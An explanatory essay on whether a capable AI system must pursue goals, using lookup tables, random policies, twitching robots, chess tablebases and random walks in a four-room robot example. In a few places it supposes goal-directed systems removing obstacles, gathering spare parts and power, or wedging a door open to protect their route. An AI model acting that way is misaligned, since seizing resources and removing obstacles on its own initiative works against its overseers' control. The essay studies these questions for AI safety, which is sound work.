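# Can an agent be capable without pursuing a goal? Lookup tables, random policies and twitching robots

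## What claim do lookup tables, random policies and twitching robots put to the test?

In artificial intelligence and the philosophy of agency, a goal-directed system is one that chooses its actions because of the outcomes they lead to. A person who finds the front door locked and walks round to the back acts in this way, and so does a chess program that compares moves by how likely they are to lead to a win. Much of the writing on AI risk assumes that very capable AI systems will be goal-directed too. The worry about these systems depends heavily on that assumption, because only a system pursuing an outcome has a reason to remove obstacles to that outcome. Some readers of this literature have drawn the stronger conclusion that any highly capable system must have a goal.

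People usually answer the stronger idea with a few deliberately odd counterexamples: a robot that only twitches, a robot driven by random numbers, and a table that lists an action for every situation. None of them seems to pursue a goal. Whether they count against the idea depends on what "capable", "goal-directed" and "cannot" mean.

### A robot in a four-room house

A house has four rooms in a square: the kitchen in the north-west corner, the hall in the north-east, the bedroom in the south-west and the study in the south-east. A door joins each pair of rooms that share a wall. A robot stands in the kitchen with a nearly flat battery, and its charger is in the study. The robot can sense which room it is in. At each step it can go north, south, east or west, stand still, or twitch, which means jerking its arm while staying in place.

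The house is the robot's environment, which is whatever lies outside the robot and responds to its actions. The robot's history is the sequence of observations and actions so far; after one step east it is "kitchen, east, hall". A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every history. One policy for the house is to go east from the kitchen, south from the hall and east from the bedroom, and to wait in the study. A robot with this policy reaches the charger in two moves. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* uses nearly the same idea, called an "agent function", which maps everything the system has perceived so far to an action.

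The word "policy" is useful because it leaves open how a system works inside. In reinforcement learning, where a training program adjusts a policy according to numerical rewards, researchers usually call the trained product an "agent". Alex Turner objects to this habit in *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”* (2023) because researchers should examine whether a trained policy works by internal planning rather than assume it through the name. Many writers in this dispute nevertheless call anything with a policy an "agent", including the twitching robot, without implying that it has goals.

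A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes or to whole histories. For the robot, it might give 1 to any history that ends on the charger and 0 to the rest. Suppose the battery will last for only two moves, the door from the hall to the study is open nine days in ten, and the door from the bedroom to the study is open six days in ten. Going through the hall has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and going through the bedroom has 0.6. An expected utility maximiser picks the action with the highest such average, so it goes east, through the hall. The designer judges the robot by a separate standard, which Russell and Norvig call a performance measure, that scores the states the environment passes through. A robot can do well on that measure even if the measure appears nowhere in its program.

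That leaves goal-directedness, which Katja Grace (2021) explains in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. One way to look for it is to change the route, for example by shutting the door between the hall and the study. The four-line policy above would then send the robot east into the hall and south against the closed door, again and again, until the battery died. A robot that chose its moves to reach the charger would turn back and go through the kitchen and the bedroom.

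Real insects fail in the same way. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If somebody takes the ball away on the way back, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. The sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and comes out to drag the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp goes back to the dragging step, and she will repeat the routine dozens of times without changing it. Both routines work well enough when nobody interferes.

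### The counterexamples

The dispute in its present form largely goes back to a forum post by an AI safety researcher. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), gave three examples of systems that are not goal-directed:

- a robot that constantly twitches;
- an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with the letter A (in the house this is "await", so the robot stands in the kitchen until its battery is flat);
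- an agent that follows a fixed policy whose action for every history came from a random generator.

In the house, the twitching robot and the letter-A agent both have a constant policy, meaning that they take the same action whatever they observe. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, Ronny Fernandez distinguishes the twitching robot from a robot that wants to twitch. A robot that maximised its total twitching over time would have a use for spare parts and a secure power supply, and Shah agrees that it would be dangerous. The robot in the example just twitches, and does nothing to prevent its motor from burning out and stopping it.

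"Random policy" has two meanings that people confuse. A random-action policy uses a random number generator to pick each action separately. A randomly drawn policy is a fixed table whose entries were chosen at random once, so it always repeats the same action in the same history. Shah's third example is a randomly drawn policy. In the discussion beneath the post, however, Shah took up a commenter's suggestion to picture the twitching robot as a random number generator wired to motor controls, which is a random-action policy.

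An observer cannot tell a random-action policy from a randomly drawn one by watching a single run. The history grows with every step, so the fixed table never uses the same entry twice in a run, and its moves look just like fresh random choices. Restarting the robot in the kitchen can reveal the difference. The fixed table produces the same first move as before, and the same second move if the house responds in the same way, while the random-action policy may choose differently. Russell and Norvig note that, for any system that randomises, an observer must try each sequence of observations many times to learn the probability of each action.

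The lookup table is similar to the examples on Shah's list, though it isn't on the list itself. A lookup-table policy is stored as an explicit list of histories with an action for each, and a default action for any history not listed. The essay *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, which studies policies that run on finite machines, uses a definition of this kind. A policy counts as a lookup table only if the robot stores it this way. One can write out any deterministic policy as a table (an infinite one, unless one limits the length of the histories), but that doesn't show how the robot chooses its actions. A randomly drawn policy is a lookup table with useless entries. With good entries, a lookup table gets the robot to the charger every time, even from the kitchen, where no constant policy can.

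### Competence, usefulness and intelligence

"Capable" is used loosely in this dispute and can mean either competent or useful. A system is competent if it reliably succeeds at a stated task, by whatever means. The twitching robot is competent at twitching but not at reaching the charger, so its competence can only be judged relative to a task. A system is useful if somebody gains value from running it, whether or not the system aims at that value. For example, a shopkeeper might put the twitching robot in the window because it draws a crowd.

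The twitching robot could still be intelligent, as Shah uses the word, so it can't be dismissed as beside the point on the grounds that it is stupid. It might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately and could work out how to bring about different outcomes, but that has no connection to the twitching. The robot would then be intelligent in the sense of having excellent knowledge, even though it would fail at nearly every task. Shah suspects that anyone who refuses to call it intelligent because it never acts on what it knows is including goals in the definition of intelligence.

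This reply seems right, but it only separates knowledge from goals. Most people who ask whether a capable system must have goals are thinking of a system that gets things done. The twitching genius doesn't, so the lookup table is the more serious challenge for them.

An agent can also pursue a goal without being competent enough to achieve it. A robot with an out-of-date map may plan a careful route to a charger that somebody has moved. The Go program AlphaGo lost to its successor AlphaZero, but it still seems right to say that AlphaGo was playing to win. A sensible definition of goal-directedness should therefore not require success.

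### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version, the necessity claim, is that a capable agent without a goal is a logical contradiction, like a married bachelor. A single possible counterexample would refute it, however wasteful or absurd, because the claim is about what is conceivable rather than what is practical. But the counterexample must be capable in the relevant sense. If "capable" means competent at hard tasks, a well-filled lookup table might qualify, but a twitching robot would not.

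A more technical version relies on theorems about rational choice. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap to something preferred. Starting with an apple, this person pays for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, and has lost three cents. More generally, according to a coherence argument, an agent whose choices break certain consistency rules will accept sure losses, so a rational agent acts as an expected utility maximiser. In Grace's reconstruction, the first premise is that, whatever you care about, you do best to give it consistent numerical values and maximise their expected sum. The theorem claim is that a very capable agent will have found and repaired any inconsistency we could spot in it, so it will look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and expected utility maximisers pursue goals.

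The last step of that chain fails if a system can meet every condition of the theorems and still have no goal. Such a system need not be good at anything. Shah introduced the twitching robot as an example. Nobody can trade it into a loss, because it does not trade, and we can always write down a utility function that ranks twitching highest. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, agrees in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness, because any behaviour is consistent with coherence.

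The tendency claim is that the processes that produce capable agents, such as engineering, commercial competition and machine learning, tend to produce goal-directed ones. This claim is more modest and much harder to refute, because an imaginary robot is not evidence against a tendency. Refuting it would require real, capable systems, produced by the ordinary methods, that don't choose their actions for the sake of outcomes, and enough of them that they couldn't be dismissed as exceptions. Turner treats one part of the claim, whether training on human feedback makes language models more agent-like, as an empirical question.

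Shah made much the same distinction in the original post, arguing that knowing an agent is intelligent is not enough to infer that it is goal-directed. Shah left the separate question of whether humans are particularly likely to build goal-directed agents for a later post. Shah answered "I wholeheartedly agree" to the objection that nobody would ever build a twitching superintelligence, and added that this objection relies on facts about the builders. In later discussion, Shah said that people probably will build goal-directed systems. Critics who read the twitching robot as an argument that advanced AI will be harmless misread Shah's position.

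### Goals in the behaviour or goals in the machinery

Everything so far has relied on an intuitive sense of which systems have goals. Shah says in the post that he is using fuzzy intuitions to mark out the category, not a formal definition, and the post follows an earlier one titled *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. Intuition is enough to judge the twitching robot but not the lookup table, because people who define goal-directedness by what a system does and people who define it by how the system works can reach opposite conclusions about the table.

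The best-known behavioural approach is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. One takes this stance by crediting a system with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what is rational given them. One can predict a good chess program this way without having read its code. On Dennett's account, any system that the method predicts reliably and well has beliefs and desires, whatever it has inside. Fernandez defends something close to this. He accepts that a system can maximise some utility function without being goal-directed, but argues that if it is a good idea for you to model the system as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you. The twitching robot fails the test because "it twitches" predicts everything it does, and talk of desires adds nothing. A pocket calculator also fails. Russell and Norvig remark that one could describe it as an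 agent that chooses to display "4" after "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand it.

A structural definition requires particular machinery. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* compares this approach with the behavioural one and emphasises how a system represents and uses its goal. A reviewer of Turner's essay gives a concrete version, in which an agent learns models of its environment, uses them to plan towards a particular goal, and carries out the plans. The reviewer also gives a behavioural definition, in which an agent is anything that effectively pursues a goal in an unknown environment, and so performs well across a large variety of environments.

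The robot's four-line policy failed at the closed door, but a longer table can list longer histories. If the entry for "kitchen, east, hall, south, hall" is "west", and the next entries lead through the kitchen and the bedroom to the study, the robot takes the other route exactly as a planner would. More lines can cover the other doors, or a charger that somebody has moved to the bedroom. For any finite list of changes over a limited number of steps, some table passes the test, even though it contains no map of the house, no representation of the charger and no search among alternatives.

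By the reviewer's structural definition, this table is not an agent, however long it grows, so if it is competent, it refutes the necessity claim. By a behavioural definition, a long enough table does pursue the charger, so it is not a counterexample. Under the intentional stance, the answer depends on who is predicting the robot. A visitor who knows nothing about the robot's insides will predict it best by assuming that it is heading for the charger, while a technician with a printout of the table can read off the next move without attributing desires to the robot. The robot is the same in both cases, which is a difficulty for the view that having a goal is a fact about the robot alone.

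A goal-directed system chooses its actions because of the outcomes they lead to, but the table sends the robot east from the kitchen only because the entry reads "east". Whoever filled in the table chose that entry with the charger in mind.

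## How can a lookup table act competently, and who puts the competence into it?

The robot's table is a small example of what Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, call a table-driven agent. The program for such an agent keeps two things in memory: a list of everything the agent has observed so far, which starts out empty, and a table with an action for every list that could arise. Each time an observation comes in, the program carries out the same three steps:

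1. It adds the observation to the end of the list.
2. It finds the row of the table that matches the whole list.
3. It returns the action in that row.

As the robot detours round the shut door, the list grows from "kitchen" to "kitchen, hall" to "kitchen, hall, hall", and the matching rows give "east", "south" and "west". The list leaves out the robot's own actions, but anyone who has the table and knows the observations can work them out, because a fixed table always gives the same action for the same observations.

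These steps would be the same for an agent that drove a taxi or played chess. Only the table would differ, so any competence the agent has comes from having the right actions in the table's rows.

### How many rows a table needs

Suppose an agent can receive |P| different observations, and will receive T of them in its lifetime. The table needs |P| rows for lists with one observation, |P|² rows for lists with two, and so on up to T:

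number of rows = |P| + |P|² + … + |P|ᵀ, which is the sum of |P|ᵗ for t from 1 to T.

With 10 possible observations and 20 steps, the table needs 10 + 100 + … + 10²⁰ rows, or about 1.1 × 10²⁰. A machine that wrote a million rows a second would take about 3.5 million years to write it. Each additional step would make the table ten times longer.

Real tasks need much larger tables. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for chess would have 10¹⁵⁰ entries or more, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For an automated taxi with a single camera delivering about 27 megabytes a second, the table for an hour of driving would need a number of rows more than 200 billion digits long. No physical agent could store such a table, no designer would have time to write it, and no agent could learn all the right entries from experience. They add that even if the table were small enough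 to build, the designer would still have no guidance on how to fill it in.

The size of the table is a poor measure of how hard the task is, though. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner in a world with two squares, which senses which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible observations. Over the lifetime of 1,000 steps that they consider, the table needs about 1.5 × 10⁶⁰² rows. A three-line program can do the same thing by sucking if the square is dirty and otherwise moving to the other square. The program is short because the right action depends only on the latest observation, while the table has a separate row for every possible past. They hope that short programs can replace vast tables in AI generally, just as a five-line program on a pocket calculator replaced the printed tables of square roots that engineers once used.

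### A table that plays perfect chess

Some very large tables do work, and the best examples come from chess. The best move in chess depends almost entirely on the current position, so a table can have one row per position instead of one per history. A table for the whole game would still be far too large, but tables for positions with only a few pieces left are feasible, and chess programmers call them endgame tablebases.

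A program builds the tablebase backwards from checkmate. It lists every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move, and marks each checkmate as lost for the player to move. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. The program applies these two rules repeatedly until it can mark no more positions, and the remaining positions are draws. Since a capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, the program has to build the smaller tables first.

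Chess tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the two kings, except the rare positions in which a player can still castle. The seven-piece set in the widely used Syzygy format dates from 2018 and takes up roughly 18 terabytes. Play from a tablebase is perfect in the sense that it never turns a won position into a draw or a drawn position into a loss. Some forced wins take more than 500 moves, well beyond what any human player could find at the board.

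A tablebase usually stores the result of each position rather than a move, so it is not strictly a lookup-table policy. The program that plays from it searches one move ahead, looking up the position that would follow each legal move and picking the move with the best result. Someone could remove this search by storing the best move in every row, and the program would play just as well. It would then be a pure lookup table that is competent at a hard task. According to the necessity claim, such a table could not exist without a goal. The table would still be useless in positions with eight pieces, because it has no rows for them.

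### When a program is too short to be a table

An outsider who sees only the moves can't tell whether a table or a calculation produces them. Alfred Harwood shows in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* that the outsider can sometimes tell if they also know the program's length. A program that adds one to a number stays the same length however many numbers it is tested on, while a table needs another row for each. If a program gives more correct answers than a table of its length could hold, it isn't a table.

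To make this precise, one needs to know how small a table can get. Harwood allows the table to use abbreviations, as long as it still has an entry for each input and each output. Suppose there are m entries altogether, half of them inputs and half outputs. Some may be the same as others, so let the i-th distinct entry occur nᵢ times, and let its abbreviation be lᵢ bits long. The length of the table is then

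L = the sum of nᵢ × lᵢ.

The abbreviations can't all be very short, because the program has to read them back without confusing one with another. Two bits, for example, only allow for four different abbreviations. The general form of this limit, the Kraft–McMillan inequality, is that the sum of 2^(−lᵢ) is at most 1. The shortest table uses up the whole allowance, so the sum is exactly 1. Minimising L under this condition, with the standard method of Lagrange multipliers, makes nᵢ proportional to 2^(−lᵢ). The nᵢ add up to m and the powers of two add up to 1, so nᵢ = m × 2^(−lᵢ), which gives

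lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ).

Common entries therefore get short abbreviations and rare ones get long abbreviations. Putting these lengths back into the formula for L gives the smallest possible table:

L_min = the sum of nᵢ × log₂(m/nᵢ) = m × H.

H is the entropy of the entries, the average number of bits needed to specify an entry. A working program would also have to search the table and expand the abbreviations, so it would be longer than L_min.

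Suppose a program 10,000 bits long has answered 502 different inputs correctly. A lookup table of those answers would have 1,004 entries, one for each input and each output. If no two entries are alike, each needs log₂ 1,004 ≈ 9.97 bits, so the smallest table takes about 10,011 bits and the program is too short to be one. With 501 inputs, the table would take about 9,989 bits, so the test could not rule it out. Harwood works through a larger case, a program of a million bits that seems to add a thousand zeros to whatever it receives, and finds that about 31,500 correct answers rule out a table.

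The test is weaker when many inputs share an output, because the shared outputs get short abbreviations. If the 502 inputs are a robot's histories and the outputs are four directions, used equally often, the smallest table takes only about 6,500 bits. An observer would need about 740 correct answers to rule out a table of 10,000 bits. Harwood therefore advises anyone who wants a quick result to choose inputs that should lead to varied outputs.

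A program that passes the test might still be computing a different function that happens to match the one it seems to compute on the inputs so far. Passing also doesn't show that the program has a goal, since a program that adds one to a number has no goal even though it isn't a lookup table.

Several readers objected in comments on the post that tables and calculations lie on a spectrum. One gave the example of a program that can only check answers, so it tries every possible answer in turn. The same reader asked about a program that simplifies the input, say by taking the remainder after division by some number, and then looks up the result in a table. Another argued that for most practical purposes, calculating a function is a very good way of compressing its table, and that nearly all real programs mix calculation and lookup.

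Harwood agrees that there is a spectrum but not that the distinction between a table and a program that calculates disappears. In a table, one can point to the row for each input, which one can't do in a program that calculates. Suppose the task is to square the last digit of a number. A program might work out the last digit and then look up its square in a list of ten. Harwood counts this as really computing the function, because the step that extracts the last digit captures something true about the function, and the program will be right for numbers nobody has tried. A table with fewer rows than there are possible inputs must fail on some inputs. If the table covers every possible input, Harwood accepts that little difference remains.

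Most programs fall between the two extremes, and for these the bound establishes less than it seems to. Tablebase programs, for instance, calculate a row number from the position instead of storing the positions.

By the same arithmetic, a table that stores only its outputs needs about half the space, and ruling out a 10,000-bit table of this kind would take about 1,000 varied answers. One commenter proposed counting only distinct outputs to exclude a table anywhere inside the program, and Harwood agreed. This stricter test cannot work for the robot in the house, because the robot has only six actions and so at most six distinct outputs, however long anyone watches it.

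### Block's conversation machine

Even if we know that a program is a lookup table, we may not know where its good entries came from. Philosophers took up this question long before the current dispute, when discussing the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) described a machine that would pass the test by looking up every reply.

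Block notes that people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, most of them gibberish. He imagines a large team going through them and keeping every conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say at each point. A machine stores these conversations. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one, and types the fourth.

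The machine responds sensibly to whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it and put it there. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about, a view he calls psychologism. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

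Block's argument allows for intelligent machines, even though every computer program owes its abilities to its programmers. He says programmers could build a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, and its later successes would then be its own. He compares his own machine to a man named Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Jones plays brilliantly, but this is no evidence that he is intelligent. Block reports being told that the story is true.

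Block estimates, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test might use a hundred of them, so the machine would have to cover 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He says the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. The claim that capability requires pursuing a goal is of the same kind, so the size of the table is no reason to keep it either.

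*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block's argument, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Even if Block is right, his conclusion is about intelligence, and applying it to goals takes a further step. That step seems reasonable to the extent that having a goal also depends on how a system chooses its actions. The machine only matches sentences to find replies, which its programmers chose because they would keep the conversation sensible.

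Block's verdict on the machine doesn't depend on its programmers, although he talks about them a great deal. In a footnote he says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its information processing would be equally elementary. So whether a competent table thinks or wants anything is a separate question from how it came to have the right entries.

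### Where the right entries come from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, focuses on where the table comes from. *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) describes an even bigger one, a "Giant Lookup Table" that replaces a human brain and gives the body the right movement for every possible sensory input. (Yudkowsky calculates that even a table of conversations of twenty ten-word remarks, in an 850-word version of English, would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries.) The essay is about whether such a body could talk about consciousness without any consciousness being involved.

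Yudkowsky asks how such an improbable table came about. Nearly all tables of that size would produce nonsense, so something must have picked out this one. The obvious way to get it is to take a full description of a human brain and compute its response to every input. In that case, Yudkowsky argues, the table's output is like speech about consciousness coming from a mobile phone, which happens only because there is a person on the other end. If a random process instead generated a vast number of tables and something then selected the one that behaves like a human, whatever did the selecting is the person on the other end of the phone.

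The philosopher can insist that someone drew the right table by pure luck. Yudkowsky answers that the improbability then comes from the philosopher, who stipulated it. This is a fair point about what the thought experiment can teach us about real systems, but it doesn't show that the lucky table is impossible. Yudkowsky accepts that a table that arose by pure chance would not be conscious.

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who works on the mathematics of agents, put forward a similar idea about agency. Garrabrant conjectured that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in at least one of three places:

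- in the program itself;
- in the causal history of the program;
- in the process that brought the program to our attention.

Garrabrant uses "agent-like architecture" to mean, roughly, a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. The conjecture resembles the idea that a correlation always has some causal explanation. For example, ice cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather causes both. When a correlation has no common cause, it may come from how somebody picked the data.

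A giant table is therefore not an immediate counterexample, because producing it may require an agent. A program that prints every possible table is not one either, because finding the good table among them may also require an agent. Chess tablebases fit the conjecture very well. The program that builds them contains the rules of chess, which are a complete model of the game, and it starts from checkmate and searches every position. Making the table involves everything on Garrabrant's list, but using it to play requires none of those things.

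If we define agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, the conjecture is true by definition and therefore uninformative. Garrabrant didn't claim to have better definitions, and mostly doubted that anyone could find any that made the conjecture both true and useful.

### The Sphex wasp

One natural test case is the wasp that goes back to check her burrow every time somebody moves her caterpillar. Her routine looks purposeful when nobody interferes, but the repeated checking makes it look like the output of a small lookup table.

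Real wasps may be less mechanical than the story suggests. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces it to Henri Fabre, a French entomologist who first observed the repetition in 1879. Fabre reported that one of his cricket-hauling wasps repeated herself as many as forty times. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter later made the story famous. But according to Keijzer, the experiments always gave mixed results, and endless repetition is not the normal outcome. The last study he found dates from 1985. Some wasps change their behaviour after enough interruptions, which a purely mechanical routine would allow only if the change were part of the routine.

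Still, the wasp in the story has no internal process that searches for a better way to store the caterpillar, so the agent-like architecture would have to be in her history, where evolution is the only candidate. A commenter raised this case with Garrabrant, who wanted the definition to be broad enough to include evolution. Garrabrant also suspected that evolution alone can't produce much more than Sphex-like behaviour, unless it produces a creature that does some searching itself.

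Natural selection resembles a search, since many variants of the routine arose and the ones that fed more larvae spread. But it has no model that predicts what a variant will do. Each variant succeeds or fails in real wasps and real burrows. One can call the ancestral wasps a "model of the world", but the commenter pointed out that definitions this loose almost guarantee that the conjecture holds. It then amounts only to the claim that behaviour so well suited to its surroundings must have got that way somehow. This is probably true, but it gives us no reason to expect a planner anywhere in that history, let alone inside the wasp.

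### A table filled by chance

A table filled at random is a harder case, because there may be nothing agent-like in its past. How often such a table succeeds depends heavily on the task.

In the four-room house with every door open, a simple table has one row per room, and each row holds one of six actions. Suppose a random generator fills in the rows. The robot reaches the charger in two moves if the kitchen row holds "east" and the hall row "south", which has a probability of 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. It also does so if the kitchen row holds "south" and the bedroom row "east", which has the same probability. So about one random table in eighteen is competent at this task, although nobody chose its actions.

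Now take the agent with ten possible observations and twenty steps, give it six actions, and suppose that exactly one of them is right in each row. If the surroundings always respond in the same way, a run uses only twenty rows. The chance that all twenty are right is 1 in 6²⁰, or about 1 in 3.7 × 10¹⁵. For the table to do well whatever it observes, all 1.1 × 10²⁰ rows must be right, and the odds against that are a number with about 86 billion billion digits. (Later work on robustness relies on this difference between succeeding in one environment and succeeding in many.)

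Garrabrant's conjecture is false if it means that competence can never come from luck, since one in eighteen random tables is competent at the task in the house. Drawing tables until one works doesn't refute the conjecture, because the testing and choosing then supply the goal, but the first table drawn might work. Garrabrant suggested that the conjecture would have to be probabilistic, and the arithmetic supports this. A competent table is weak evidence of an agent in its past when the task is as easy as the one in the house. If a task needs even twenty correct rows, luck is a very poor explanation, although a blind selection process could still have produced the table.

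Under a structural definition of goals, the lucky table still refutes the necessity claim, and no agent had to fill it in. But the entries in any table people could actually build for a hard task would almost certainly come from search or selection. Such a table could still do harm. If a planning robot would wedge a door open to protect its route to the charger, a table computed from that robot's choices has "wedge the door" in the corresponding row, and a robot running the table will wedge the door too.

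## What can a random or constant policy accomplish?

A random-action policy can't succeed through a single lucky draw the way a randomly filled table can. It still does well at some tasks, for reasons that vary by task.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Against any given move, a player who chooses uniformly, giving each move a probability of one third, has an expected payoff of

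1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 0 = 0.

This holds for all three moves, so it holds for any mixture of them, and even a brilliant opponent can only break even on average. No other strategy could guarantee more than zero, because both players could then use it and both would expect to win, which is impossible when one player's gain is the other's loss.

The uniform player is competent at not losing on average, but not at beating weak opponents. Against someone who always plays rock, it still averages zero, while always playing paper would win every round.

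It also depends on the three moves being equally good. If a win with rock paid two points, a uniform player would lose an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always played rock. The safe mixture would then be a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. Randomness keeps the player unpredictable, but somebody who understands the payoffs has to choose the probabilities.

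### Wandering through a building

Random moves can also get a robot to its charger. Suppose the robot in the four-room house picks one of its six actions at random at each step. Two of the six take it through a door, so it changes rooms once every three steps on average. If the battery lasts, it reaches the charger after 12 steps on average, compared with two on the planned route.

A walker who leaves each room by a door picked at random is taking what mathematicians call a random walk on a graph, with a vertex for each room and an edge for each door. Suppose there are n rooms and m doors, every door opens both ways, and every room can be reached from any other. The walker then needs at most 2m(n − 1) steps on average to visit every room. In *Stationary distribution and cover time of random walks on random digraphs*, Cooper and Frieze (2011) credit this bound to Aleliunas, Karp, Lipton, Lovász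 and Rackoff. For 100 rooms and 200 doors, the bound is 2 × 200 × 99 = 39,600 steps.

The proof relies on the doors opening both ways. In the long run, the walker spends a fraction d/(2m) of its time in a room with d doors, as the thesis *The Cover Time of Random Walks on Graphs* (2012) shows. It leaves through each of those doors equally often, so it passes through any given door in a given direction once every 2m steps on average. Between two passages from room A to room B, it has to get from B back to A and then to B again. A round trip between neighbouring rooms therefore takes at most 2m steps on average. Some set of n − 1 doors links all the rooms without forming a loop. A tour that uses each of these doors once in each direction visits every room and consists of n − 1 round trips.

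According to *The Cover Time of Deterministic Random Walks* (2010), this work began in 1979 with the problem of finding out whether two points in a network are connected while using very little memory. A random walker has to store little more than its current position, whereas a walker that drew a map would need enough memory for the whole network.

Even a fixed list of moves can take the robot through every room without using its sensor. In the house with every door open, "east, south, west, north, east" covers all four rooms from any starting point, provided that the robot stays put when it hits a wall. Karloff, Paturi and Simon (1988) discuss lists that visit every vertex in any connected graph with n vertices and d edges at each vertex. They report a result of Aleliunas and others that a random list with a length of the order of d²n³ log n is very likely to do this.

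One-way doors can make the number of steps a random walker needs grow exponentially with the number of rooms. In an example from Cooper and Frieze, n rooms form a line, and the first room leads only to the second. Every later room except the last has one door to the next room and one back to the first, so the walker must choose correctly n − 2 times in a row to reach the last room. This takes 3 × 2ⁿ⁻² − 2 steps on average, which is about 786,000 for 20 rooms and about 10³⁰ for 100 rooms. With two-way doors between neighbouring rooms, the earlier formula gives at most 722 steps for 20 rooms.

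One-way doors don't always cause such delays. *Random Walk on Directed Dynamic Graphs* (2011) gives a much smaller bound, polynomial in the number of rooms, for balanced graphs, where each room has as many ways in as ways out. The bad example is unbalanced because nearly every room leads back to the first, which has only one way out. A random walker succeeds in buildings where a wrong turn doesn't set it back far.

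The random robot in the house also wanders off the charger soon after reaching it, and in the long run it spends a quarter of its time in each room. To stop at the charger, it would need an extra rule for recognising it.

### Guessing the combination of a lock

A lock with six digits has a million combinations, so a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it. At one guess a second, a machine guessing at random will hit the right combination after about eleven and a half days on average. But if it only spins the dials, it will spin past that combination a second later. Somebody has to add a part that tests the lock after each guess and stops the machine when the lock opens.

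Programmers call this pairing of guesser and test generate-and-test, and it is already a search. The guesser favours no combination over any other, but the test accepts only the one that opens the lock. The machine as a whole therefore settles on a combination because of what it does, and if the owner resets the lock, the machine will find the new one. This is a very simple kind of goal-directed behaviour, which neither part would show alone. The machine doesn't need a model of the lock, because it tries its guesses on the real one.

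Once somebody knows the combination, a second machine with a constant policy can dial it, just as a lookup table can play moves that a search found.

How long the search takes depends on how much the test reveals. If each wheel clicked at its correct digit, random guessing would take ten tries per wheel on average, or 60 tries in all instead of a million.

### Choosing by the results of random play

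Reinforcement learning programs often start by acting at random too, and in the worst case their task is like opening the lock. With A possible actions at each of T steps, there are Aᵀ sequences, and if only one earns a reward, a program may have to try almost all of them. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, investigated why such programs still succeed so often. They collected 155 environments without randomness from Atari games, a set of procedurally generated games and simple grid worlds, and worked out every state and reward in each.

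The random policy's value for an action in a given state is the average total reward from taking that action and then acting at random until the end. The greedy rule, which always takes the action with the highest value, was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments where these values were calculated. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 of the environments, and the greedy rule was optimal in 80 of those.

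The random policy need not have done well in the 104 environments. Laidlaw and colleagues describe it as "about as far as one can get from the optimal policy". The house shows how a random policy can do badly while a robot that acts greedily on its results does well. Suppose all the doors are open and the battery lasts for two moves. If the robot goes east or south first, a random second action reaches the charger with probability 1/6. After any other first action, the probability is zero. The greedy robot compares actions by their results, so it goes east or south and then takes the one action that leads to the study. It succeeds every time, while the random robot, which makes no such comparison, succeeds one time in eighteen.

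A program that doesn't know the values has to estimate them from trial runs. The one that Laidlaw and colleagues analyse tries every sequence of k actions and follows each with m random runs. The effective horizon is

H = k + log_A m,

with k and m chosen to make H as small as possible while the program still has at least an even chance of finding the optimal policy. The search takes T² × Aᴴ steps, so H measures how far ahead the program in effect has to search exhaustively. At the lock, the correct first digit has a value of only 1/100,000 and the other nine have a value of zero. The program therefore needs so many random runs to spot the right digit that H is about as long as the combination. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, H is at most 10.2.

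The pattern also appears in less predictable environments. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. In more than half of the altered environments, the greedy rule still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return.

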